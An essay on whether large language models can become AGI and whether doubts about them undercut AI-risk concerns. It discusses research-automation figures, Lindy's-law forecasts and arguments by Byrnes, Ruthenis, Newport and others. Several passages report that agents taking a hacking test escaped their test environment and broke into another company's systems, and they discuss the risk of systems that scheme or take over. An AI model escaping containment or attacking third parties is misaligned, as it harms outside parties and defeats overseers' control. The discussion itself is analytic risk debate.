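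A higher score can also just mean that the model did more work. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses "grasp" for how well a system performs with a given amount of work, and "grind" for success that takes a great deal of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, which sounds like grind. Letting a model think for longer doesn't change its grasp, but training it on reasoning can increase its grasp if it learns a method that it can reuse.

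How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Cheap grind is enough if AGI means doing economically valuable work, but not if it means learning as efficiently as a person.

### Could LLMs find what is missing?

Even if Sutton is right that AGI needs a kind of continual learning that no current LLM has, LLMs could still lead to AGI by helping researchers invent that kind of learning. They would only have to be good at AI research, which is much narrower than everything people can do. The companies that build LLMs now publish figures on how close their models are to being good at it.

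OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention:

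| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rapid gains were measured on work that researchers wanted done, rather than on an artificial test. But the averages combine very different results. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" when they perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

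The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, so they don't show that agents can do 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably prefer to hand over tasks that an agent has some chance of completing. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it probably removes some of the most open-ended work. An agent is also less likely to complete a whole project than a single task. If a project consists of five tasks, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, it will complete all five about 2% of the time unless someone catches its mistakes.

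In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI said in November that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

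OpenAI's researchers were also using far more machine labour than before. By mid-August the agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record, though the company also had more computing power. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. If agents took over three quarters of a researcher's work and finished it instantly, the researcher would be at most four times as fast, because the remaining quarter would take as long as before.

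Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company calculated its own figure. Staff listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI divided the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and Claude, but none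 of it was fully autonomous.

Having Claude rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness, and even a separate copy may miss the same errors. The rise from 1% to 26% may also overstate how much Claude improved. If many kinds of work were just below the threshold for "led" in February, a modest improvement would have pushed them all over it. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators verify the figures. Until then, the 26% reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) is best read as an informed estimate by a company that sells the product.

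### How well models choose experiments

An agent could write all of a laboratory's code and still be unable to judge which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that judgment separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

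Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computation each side needed to reach the same score, s:

m = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

If the expert reached a score after 40 hours of computing and the model reached it after 20, m is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, averaged 2.3. The 95% interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied so much between tasks. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the best models' m has doubled about every three months.

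This is the best evidence that LLMs can do more in research than follow instructions. But the final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no acceleration. The models also had basic weaknesses. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much a result varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

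The conditions also favored the models, because every task came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, a researcher looking for a new kind of learning algorithm would have to start without such a score.

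To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature. None contained a component that was new in its structure, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts also mostly combined known methods and invented nothing, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention. So the test isn't evidence that models are less inventive than experts, but it doesn't support the hope that they will invent whatever AGI still needs.

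It also gave everyone a problem to solve, whereas a good researcher has to find one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and comparing their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where chance would give 50% and the estimate for other human researchers was 77%. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, and researchers can agree with one another and be wrong. But the result suggests that models are further behind at judging which research is worth doing than at carrying it out.

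Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' skill at AI research is becoming harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop, partly because that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

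Sunehag suggests a stricter test of whether AI is improving itself: each system in a series should help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Progress can speed up without meeting this test, for example because a company uses more agents. OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays are evidence of more work. The rising efficiency in TasteVal is closer to what the test requires, though only for small problems that someone else has defined.

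The argument that LLMs will find what is missing is plausible but unproven. They already speed up parts of research other than coming up with ideas. They may well find the missing piece if it is a clever combination of known methods, but there is much less evidence that they can help if it requires a new concept.

### Has any other method worked as well?

Defenders of LLMs can also argue that there is no better alternative. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are very good at their own tasks, but neither can do the other's, while a single LLM can write a program, translate a contract and explain a proof. RoboJEPA still fails most of the time at moving an object from one place to another.

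In July 2026 this argument came up in a dispute over The Atlantic's article *Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster*. The reply was that success also depends on money. Both sides had a point. The article's title doesn't settle much, because a technology can be wasteful and unreliable and still work better than everything else.

The reply about money is strongest for world models. RoboJEPA learned to push an object towards a target after training that took about 10²² arithmetic operations. The 70-billion-parameter language model in the table above, which dates from 2022, took about 6 × 10²³, or 60 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. LeCun has raised about a billion dollars for AMI Labs, while Meta was investing tens of billions in data centres when he left. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn,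 2026) quotes LeCun's complaint that the industry is "completely LLM-pilled" and that everyone is "digging the same trench".

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better. Neural networks, for example, spent decades out of favour before graphics chips made them practical.

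Before ChatGPT, excellent researchers had plenty of money to pursue approaches other than LLMs. DeepMind was famous for reinforcement learning in games, and a team of agents trained by OpenAI beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. OpenAI also taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube that year, but had closed its robotics team by 2021. LeCun's group at Meta had about ten years to work on predicting video. None of these projects led to a system as general as an LLM, and investors moved to LLMs largely because LLMs had started to work.

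This makes LLMs a sensible bet, but being ahead of other methods doesn't show that they can lead to general AI. They could still be a detour, since a method that needs another decade of research will look worse than its rivals until it succeeds.

### Hassabis, who builds LLMs and expects to need more

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is hard to place in either camp. He leads development of Gemini, one of the most successful LLMs, yet he said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. According to Kahn, he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not through models built exactly like today's, and thought "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs".

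The abilities Hassabis considers missing are learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Chollet, Sutton and LeCun each point to some of the same gaps. Hassabis thus accepts something close to the narrow claim. But the breakthrough or two he thinks is needed might be added to an LLM, so he isn't committed to the broad claim, and he evidently doesn't regard his own work on Gemini as a detour.

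Hassabis's opinion carries some weight because he has a commercial reason to say that LLMs are enough, but his company made its name with other methods and might like to see them return. He also sets a higher standard than most of his competitors, since he wants AGI to have every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same meeting that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. A system could meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI long before it met Hassabis's.

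One missing ability, Hassabis said, is coming up with important conjectures, which he considers much harder than solving existing ones. Ten months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that a person had made in 1859.

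## Whether doubts about LLMs answer worries about AI risk

Many people take comfort in the broad claim that no system built around an LLM will ever be AGI. They reason that someone would first have to invent another kind of AI, so AGI is a long way off and its dangers can wait. People who make the risk charge reply that worries about AI are older than LLMs and don't depend on them, and that another kind of AI might arrive soon.

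The charge that critics attack a strawman is right about the long run. It is much weaker against people who only doubt that a catastrophe is a few years away, because most forecasts of a catastrophe that soon are based on how fast LLMs are improving.

### How long until the next breakthrough?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that AGI need not be far off even if LLMs can't become AGI. He sets aside whether they can and asks how big a breakthrough would be needed if they can't. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. As Alexander reads him, LeCun would go back only to the step before LLMs, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

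To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If the field has gone t years without a breakthrough of a certain size, the probability that it will wait at least another s years is

P(wait ≥ s) = t / (t + s)

The transformer dates from 2017, so t is 9. The formula gives one half when s is 9, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years. It gives three quarters when s is 3, which leaves a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for a breakthrough of that size is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one in a little over five. He points out that three to five years is about how long people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take.

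The formula comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that it is in the second half, with less time ahead than behind, and a 25% chance that it is in the last quarter, with at most a third as long to go as it has already lasted. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this reasoning can't give a prediction from age alone, because you also need some idea of how long things of that kind usually last.

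Caves's earlier paper, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, applies the rule to the musical *Cats*, which had run for 6,263 days by the end of November 1999. Under the rule, the show had a one in five chance of running at least another 68.6 years and a one in 20 chance of running at least another 326 years. It closed on Broadway the following September, and the chance of its closing that soon was about 4% under the rule.

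Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether AI breakthroughs are that sort of case. One gave the example of a bus that comes about every 20 minutes. If you have waited 17 minutes, you should expect it soon, not in another 17. Another compared the search for a breakthrough to a video game in which defeated enemies sometimes drop a rare item. If you don't know how rare the item is, every failure is a reason to expect a longer wait. The game is the better comparison, because breakthroughs have no timetable.

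The choice of starting date matters a great deal. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, and the reasoning models of 2024. The same formula gives very different results for each:

| A breakthrough as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 91% |
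| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 69% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 56% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 25% |

Some readers thought the gaps between past advances were better evidence than the time since the last one. On Alexander's list, the gaps after 1967 are 43, seven, five and two years, which suggests the next advance is close. But people remember recent events in more detail, and few would call the change in 2024 as important as deep learning, so the shrinking gaps may be due more to the choice of events than to the pace of AI progress.

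The formula also contains a hidden assumption. According to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), if the average remaining lifetime is proportional to present age, lifetimes follow a power law. The general version of the formula is then

P(wait ≥ s) = (t / (t + s))ᵏ

Alexander's version has k = 1. If k is 2, the average remaining wait equals the time already waited, and many people would state Lindy's law that way. The median wait for a breakthrough as big as the transformer then falls from nine years to 3.7. If k is one half, it rises to 27 years. Nobody knows the right value of k for AI. Even with k = 1, Gott's 95% range for the wait runs from 12 weeks to 351 years.

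The 25% is therefore closer to a guess than to a measurement. It is also the probability of a breakthrough of a certain size, which might not be enough to produce AGI. Hassabis thinks AGI may need two such breakthroughs. The formula can't usefully estimate the wait for the second, because t is zero once the first arrives and the formula then predicts the second immediately.

But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. Someone who says AGI is too far off to matter has to be confident that the wait will be long, and nothing in the history of AI justifies that confidence. Even the 1967 date leaves a one in four chance of AGI within 20 years.

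Alexander suspects that the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because AI now has far more researchers and will soon have AI systems helping them. LeCun would answer that most of these researchers are working on the same approach. Adding researchers brings a new method closer only if some of the newcomers are looking for one.

### Would companies simply switch methods?

Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't rely on Lindy's law. In the past, he says, when more computing power stopped improving one method's results, new methods let progress continue. LLMs still improve as companies make them bigger, so the companies have little reason to risk trying anything else. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already knew about, and then progress would resume at the old rate.

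This argument assumes that one of those alternatives would work. Researchers had plenty of ideas during the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Alexander could reply that they lacked the computers that companies now have. He makes a similar point about the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, when researchers mostly worked on scaling up. A method invented in 2030 could use the data centres that companies built for LLMs.

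It might still lack data. LLMs were able to grow quickly partly because the internet was already full of text. RoboJEPA already seems to be near the limit of what its present data and training allow.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from a week earlier, deals with the related objection that all exponential growth eventually levels off. Alexander accepts that it does, but anyone who uses this to argue that AI will stay harmless also has to show that growth will level off before AI becomes dangerous.

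### Why Byrnes fears what comes after LLMs

Someone can doubt LLMs and still think AI is very dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or tools developers add, though he says he could be wrong. He also thinks researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% or less are wildly over-optimistic.

Byrnes thinks LLMs will never, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can. The design of the brain has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and people with that same design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found. He thinks LLM developers are working around its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

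He guesses that once someone finds this core, training a human-level system from scratch will take about one gaming graphics card. Going from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence might take no more than two years and 30 person-years of work. He compares this to AlphaZero, which had to work its way up to skilled human play but then needed little extra work to go far beyond it. An LLM gets much of its ability quickly from human text, which he thinks also limits how far it can go.

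If Byrnes is right, the world would get almost no warning. Tens of thousands of people could build such a system, and a government that watched every large data centre would probably miss it. He also expects such a system to be much more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs.

The figures are very speculative. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need a thousandth of the computing power used to train LLMs in 2022, which is about 6 × 10²⁰ operations if DeepMind's 2022 model is the baseline. RoboJEPA needed roughly 17 times as many just to learn to push an object towards a target. Byrnes would answer that a different algorithm makes such comparisons irrelevant. That may be true, but then no existing system can support his estimate.

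An obvious objection is that if so powerful a method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that useful ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time. He also mentions that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, though it might still have an elegant proof. It has since been proved after 167 years, which fits his argument that a problem can stay open for a long time without being impossible. But Claude's part in the proof is hard to reconcile with his prediction that LLMs would only ever be research tools in the same category as Google or a programming library.

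The brain is good evidence that human-level intelligence is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone will soon learn to build it. One of Newport's readers points out that mind reading should also be possible in principle, since thoughts are physical processes, but nobody seems close to it. Byrnes himself estimates that AGI is 5 to 25 years away and adds, "who knows really".

### Are LLMs safe because they are limited?

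Thane Ruthenis makes a related argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post. Some researchers had argued that the old fears about AI were mistaken because LLMs showed no sign of secretly plotting against their makers. Ruthenis accepts the evidence but concludes that LLMs are not the kind of system people had feared.

Ruthenis says fears about AI came from looking at humans, who make plans, deceive each other and fight over small differences in values, and who do these things better the more intelligent they are. A system that can't plot won't take over the world, but he thinks it won't invent new fields of science on its own either, because both depend on the same ability. So a developer who gives LLMs that ability also removes the reason they are safe.

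He imagines a developer who correctly concludes that LLMs are harmless and later fixes a weakness in the design with a small change. The new system works much better, but everyone still considers it a slightly modified LLM, so nobody checks whether the old reasons for calling it safe still apply.

One commenter objected that an LLM agent could be capable without being dangerous. It might automate research by reasoning in written text, which people can read, while being unable to plot in the hidden computation behind a single token. The commenter put the chance of this at around 15%, and others thought it was higher. Ruthenis conceded that "nearly no data" may have been too strong a title, but mostly stood by the argument.

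Some of what has happened since then fits his story. He thought developers could safely make LLMs a thousand times bigger if they kept training them the same way. Instead, developers added much more reinforcement learning and put the models in harnesses that let them act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A chatbot that only answered questions could not have done that. But Ruthenis also expected LLMs to do nothing "really interesting", and the Riemann proof counts against that, even though a mathematician guided it.

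### Why people are worried now

Critics of AI alarm can accept that the fears are older than LLMs and still object to their urgency. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others began discussing rogue superintelligence as a hypothetical in the early 2000s. He thinks the release of ChatGPT changed the question from what would happen if superintelligence arrived to what will happen when it does. He compares their discussions to a talk on building fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, given by someone who can't explain how to clone one.

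Byrnes replied in the comments that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them thought it would take 15 years instead of five, people should certainly be discussing fences. He said that LLM sceptics such as Chollet, LeCun and Sutton still consider superintelligence plausible or even likely within 20 years. People plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure without proof of what will happen.

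This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore superintelligence until someone can explain how to build it, but a weaker one to Newport's point about urgency. Another reader noted that 20-year forecasts from people who reject LLMs can't be based on LLM progress and seem to be mostly guesswork. The same reader added that experts have long been too optimistic about fusion power and self-driving cars. Byrnes's 20 years is also much longer than the five years or less that some heads of AI companies talk about.

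Newport and Byrnes also disagree about a remark Yudkowsky made to the journalist Ezra Klein. Asked about critics who think AI progress is stalling, Yudkowsky said he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport takes this to mean that newcomers have no right to an opinion. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky was talking about people who had only just heard of AI and assumed that if LLMs fail, superintelligence is impossible. Byrnes's reading is more likely, since Yudkowsky had been worrying about AI for well over a decade before LLMs existed.

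Still, Yudkowsky's proposals for what to do now depend partly on LLMs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would be fatal however people build it. According to one of Newport's readers, the book also calls for a ban on stronger LLMs because the next upgrade might turn out to be superintelligent. If LLMs can't become superintelligent, that reason for the ban is wrong, but the book's main warning still applies.

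The blogger Noah Smith faced the strawman charge. In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he argued that LLMs only produce text, and only when someone prompts them, so they have no way to wipe anyone out. He compared them to a fake hand in a sleeve. People see the hand and assume there is an arm, just as they encounter good conversation and assume there is a human-like mind.

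A reader complained on Noahpinion that "basically no one" in AI safety believed LLMs would destroy the world, and that LLMs were worrying as a milestone on the way to something more powerful. Smith replied that he disputed the milestone claim. It assumes that LLMs lead toward AGI, and he thought the two were different in kind. He had also written that Yudkowsky's warnings weren't about the products of the day, and that AGI might one day kill everyone. He was therefore not attacking a strawman, though his title makes it look that way.

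In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from February 2026, Smith says his mistake was to overlook that code is also a language. An LLM that writes and runs programs can do much more than talk. His biggest worry now is that a terrorist will get an AI to design deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. The AI in this scenario needs no goals of its own and might be bad at plenty of things that people do easily, so the danger hardly depends on whether LLMs can become AGI.

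Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, gives a cruder picture of the people he criticises in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). He presents them as claiming that systems like ChatGPT and Claude are about to turn into runaway superintelligence. Some of them do believe that, but Byrnes and Ruthenis fear that something else will succeed where LLMs fail. Kaplan himself argues that intelligence isn't a measurable quantity, that self-improvement always reaches a limit, and that computers have no goals except those people give them. These objections aren't really about LLMs either.

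Kaplan thinks the Hugging Face break-in supports the last point, because the AI went back to its assigned task afterwards instead of pursuing aims of its own. But it attacked another company to do well on a test. Yudkowsky told Klein that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants, and an AI with an assigned goal could do harm in the same way.

The break-in made some people take older arguments more seriously. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such change. The writer had read Yudkowsky's warnings in 2022 and found them intellectually convincing but not very real. Only after the attack did extinction or loss of control within a few years seem plausible. This is one person's account, but it supports Newport's view of where the urgency comes from. Alexander's own advice also supports it, since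 he says the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from the progress of LLMs.

### When the strawman charge is fair

Whether the critics are attacking a strawman depends on what they conclude. Suppose someone believes that there is a 50% chance of LLMs becoming AGI within ten years, and a 20% chance of another method doing so if LLMs don't. The total probability of AGI within ten years is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

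If LeCun then convinces this person that LLMs can't become AGI, the total falls from 60% to 20%. That is a big change and a good reason to revise one's plans. It is still far too high a probability to ignore if AGI might kill everyone. (The 20% might also change. It would fall if the person had been counting on LLMs to help invent the other method, and rise if investors gave up on LLMs and paid for alternatives.)

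The charge is therefore fair against anyone who concludes that AI will never be dangerous because LLMs will never be AGI. Byrnes says he has met many people who reason this way, but Alexander names none. He mentions LeCun and Marcus only as people who think the field took a wrong turn, and Marcus expects AGI to come eventually. Critics of worries about AI risk could fairly ask for better examples before accepting that this is their argument.

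The strawman charge is unfair to people who reject a particular forecast. If a company says its next few models will be superintelligent, doubts about LLMs are the right kind of objection. Replying that some other kind of AI might be superintelligent would be evasive, because that is a different forecast and needs its own evidence. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained about a similar shift, in which people argue that even a 10% or 25% chance of disaster justifies action, then live as if disaster were almost certain. Another reader replied that these may be different people, and that someone who believes the risk is 90% can honestly argue that 10% would be enough. Both are right, but a 25% chance of disaster is no reason to abandon plans that make sense in the other 75% of cases.

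The charge also doesn't apply to Newport's more recent argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September 2026, Newport says that superintelligence is many innovations away and that scaling LLMs alone won't be nearly enough. But he also blames the Hugging Face attack on companies so keen to reach superintelligence that they ran reckless experiments, and he wants outsiders to intervene.

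His confidence that superintelligence is far off is harder to defend. In his earlier essay, he wrote that the best coding models struggled with anything beyond basic demonstrations. OpenAI's agents now complete about a third of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they get. An argument from the current weaknesses of LLMs can go out of date quickly, though this progress doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

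### What to say in public

Someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end and that AGI would be dangerous has to decide whether to argue that LLMs are a dead end. Byrnes usually prefers not to. Some people want superintelligence as soon as possible and don't worry about the danger, and he would rather leave them working on what he thinks is the wrong method. He also doesn't want to discourage people who are preparing for dangerous LLMs, because there are few of them and he might be wrong.

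From this point of view, the detour claim is good news. If OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years, as Chollet complained, it gave safety researchers that much more time to prepare.

Byrnes also worries about anti-AI campaigns that mainly target LLMs. He thinks the most dangerous research comes from people who are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful and who publish small experiments online. When activists attack LLMs, these researchers can agree with them and present their own work as the safer choice. He says nearly all of them already describe it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" and "robustness". He believes they are sincere but mistaken.

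Newport and Byrnes agree that LLMs won't become superintelligent, but that doesn't settle what a government should do about the companies that build them. Newport wants to rein in OpenAI and Anthropic, and reassures readers that this wouldn't stall AI in general, because many impressive systems have little to do with LLMs. If he is right about superintelligence, this would reduce hacking and other harm with little downside, but if Byrnes is right, it could push money and talent towards the research Byrnes fears most.

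Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. A government that hears only about LLMs may write rules that apply only to huge data centres, and few people will prepare for a system that needs much less computing power. Keeping quiet probably doesn't hide much either, since LeCun, Marcus and Sutton publicly say that LLMs are the wrong method, and Byrnes himself published his argument about imitation.

One of Newport's readers suggests banning superintelligence rather than stronger LLMs. Such a ban would apply to any method, and it would win support more easily because it wouldn't take away anything people are close to having. Kaplan objects that no test can tell a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. Byrnes doubts that any regulator could stop people from experimenting with small models and publishing the results.

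## Who treats "AI" and "LLM" as the same thing

People who disagree about the risks of AI often mean different things by "AI". Byrnes uses it to include systems nobody has invented yet, while many others use it for ChatGPT and its competitors. The charge that people say "AI" when they mean only LLMs is true of some journalists, companies and critics of the AI industry. It hardly applies to LeCun, Marcus and Sutton, who usually say "LLM" when they mean LLMs and all want another kind of AI.

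### From a research field to a chatbot

The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. The topics they planned to study included neural networks, programming languages and self-improving machines. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, considers the term to have been marketing from the start. McCarthy needed one name for a mixed set of projects, and he wanted to keep them apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of feedback and control. Willison (2024), in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, quotes McCarthy's 1988 explanation that he didn't want to accept Wiener "as a guru" or have to argue with him.

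The name then went in and out of fashion. Critical reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 led to funding cuts. During these periods, known as "AI winters", researchers kept working on translation, speech or image processing, often without calling their work AI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, recalls that between about 2014 and 2019 people in industry still tended to say "machine learning" or "deep learning". He thinks "AI" came back because LLMs felt a little closer to the machines of science fiction.

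ChatGPT also brought in people who had never followed AI research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in a March 2025 report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) was perhaps most people's first introduction to AI, and that people now used the word "as if it refers to a single thing". Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* (2025) quotes the report. One reader, who had worked in AI in the early 1980s, commented that the work then had almost nothing in common with today's. In *Archaeology in the AI Era* (2026), Eric Kansa wrote that people who talk about AI generally mean LLMs and related technologies.

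The rest of the field is still there. Bender's examples of what people call AI include these:

| System | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | A protein's sequence of amino acids | The protein's likely shape |
| A Go program | A position on the board | A good next move |
| A recommendation system | Records of what people liked | Suggestions |
| A face-matching system | Photographs | A judgment on whether they show the same person |
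| An LLM | A sequence of tokens | A probability for each possible next token |

These systems also go wrong in different ways. A chatbot can invent a court case, while a face-matching system can pick out the wrong suspect.

### What the public and the press mean

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed the roles that "AI" and "ChatGPT" play in the sentences of news reports, such as a tool that somebody uses. They found that journalists often used the two words interchangeably. But "AI" appeared in a much wider range of roles, and the mix of those roles didn't change much after ChatGPT came out. They conclude that ChatGPT added to the meanings of "AI" rather than replacing them.

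Students' writing changed in a similar way. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) compared essays from an online course before and after ChatGPT's release. The term "generative AI" became about 53 times as common, rising from less than one occurrence per million to 39. The older term "natural language processing" also increased and remained more common, at 66 per million. In the two assignments that gave students the most freedom, the broader topics hardly changed.

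*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected thousands of metaphors for AI from members of the public. About 10% compared it to a brain, 8% to a robot and 5% to a library or something similar. These metaphors are weak evidence about which systems people had in mind. It is natural to compare a chatbot to a librarian, and a robot sounds more like science fiction, but someone who has only ever used ChatGPT might still call it a robot.

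Researchers sometimes encourage the confusion. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined AI for respondents as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require a human. It then asked members of the public whether they had tried "current AI models", but its examples were all chatbots or image generators, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. Someone who relied on a spam filter but had never used a chatbot would probably have answered no.

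Together these studies suggest that people often use "AI" to mean chatbots but still use it in its older senses. None of the studies included a question about which systems people had in mind, although one would be easy to add.

### Complaints from both sides

Defenders of AI complain that critics blame the whole field for the faults of chatbots. After Adam Mastroianni compared AI to a bag of words in his newsletter, Experimental History, one reader asked him not to write "AI" when he meant "specifically LLMs". The reader largely agreed with him about LLMs and welcomed pushback against the hype, but said that "AI" also covers algorithms nobody has invented yet, some of which might be more like "a new intelligent species on our planet".

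Another reader retorted that "AI" evidently means "whatever I want it to mean". The objection has some merit, because if the word includes every future algorithm, no failure of a present system can count against AI. But this is a problem only if someone uses future algorithms to defend today's products, and the first reader was warning people about future algorithms.

*The average AI criticism has gotten lazy, and that's dangerous* makes a related complaint. The short post quotes and endorses a warning against dismissing "AI" as useless. Its writer agrees with AI's critics on much else, and wants AI companies to behave more ethically and share their gains more widely. The writer worries that while critics keep calling the technology nonsense, OpenAI could become powerful enough to "make Microsoft, AT&T and Standard Oil look like lemonade stands".

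Critics of the industry complain that companies use the word "AI" to give their products credit they haven't earned. For chatbots, much of this credit comes from the idea of AGI. Farrell and Shalizi observe in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that LLMs went in a few years from a technical improvement in machine translation to the "royal road to AGI". They say the myths about AGI are at least 20 years older than LLMs. Their point is fair, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't fulfil the promise of AGI.

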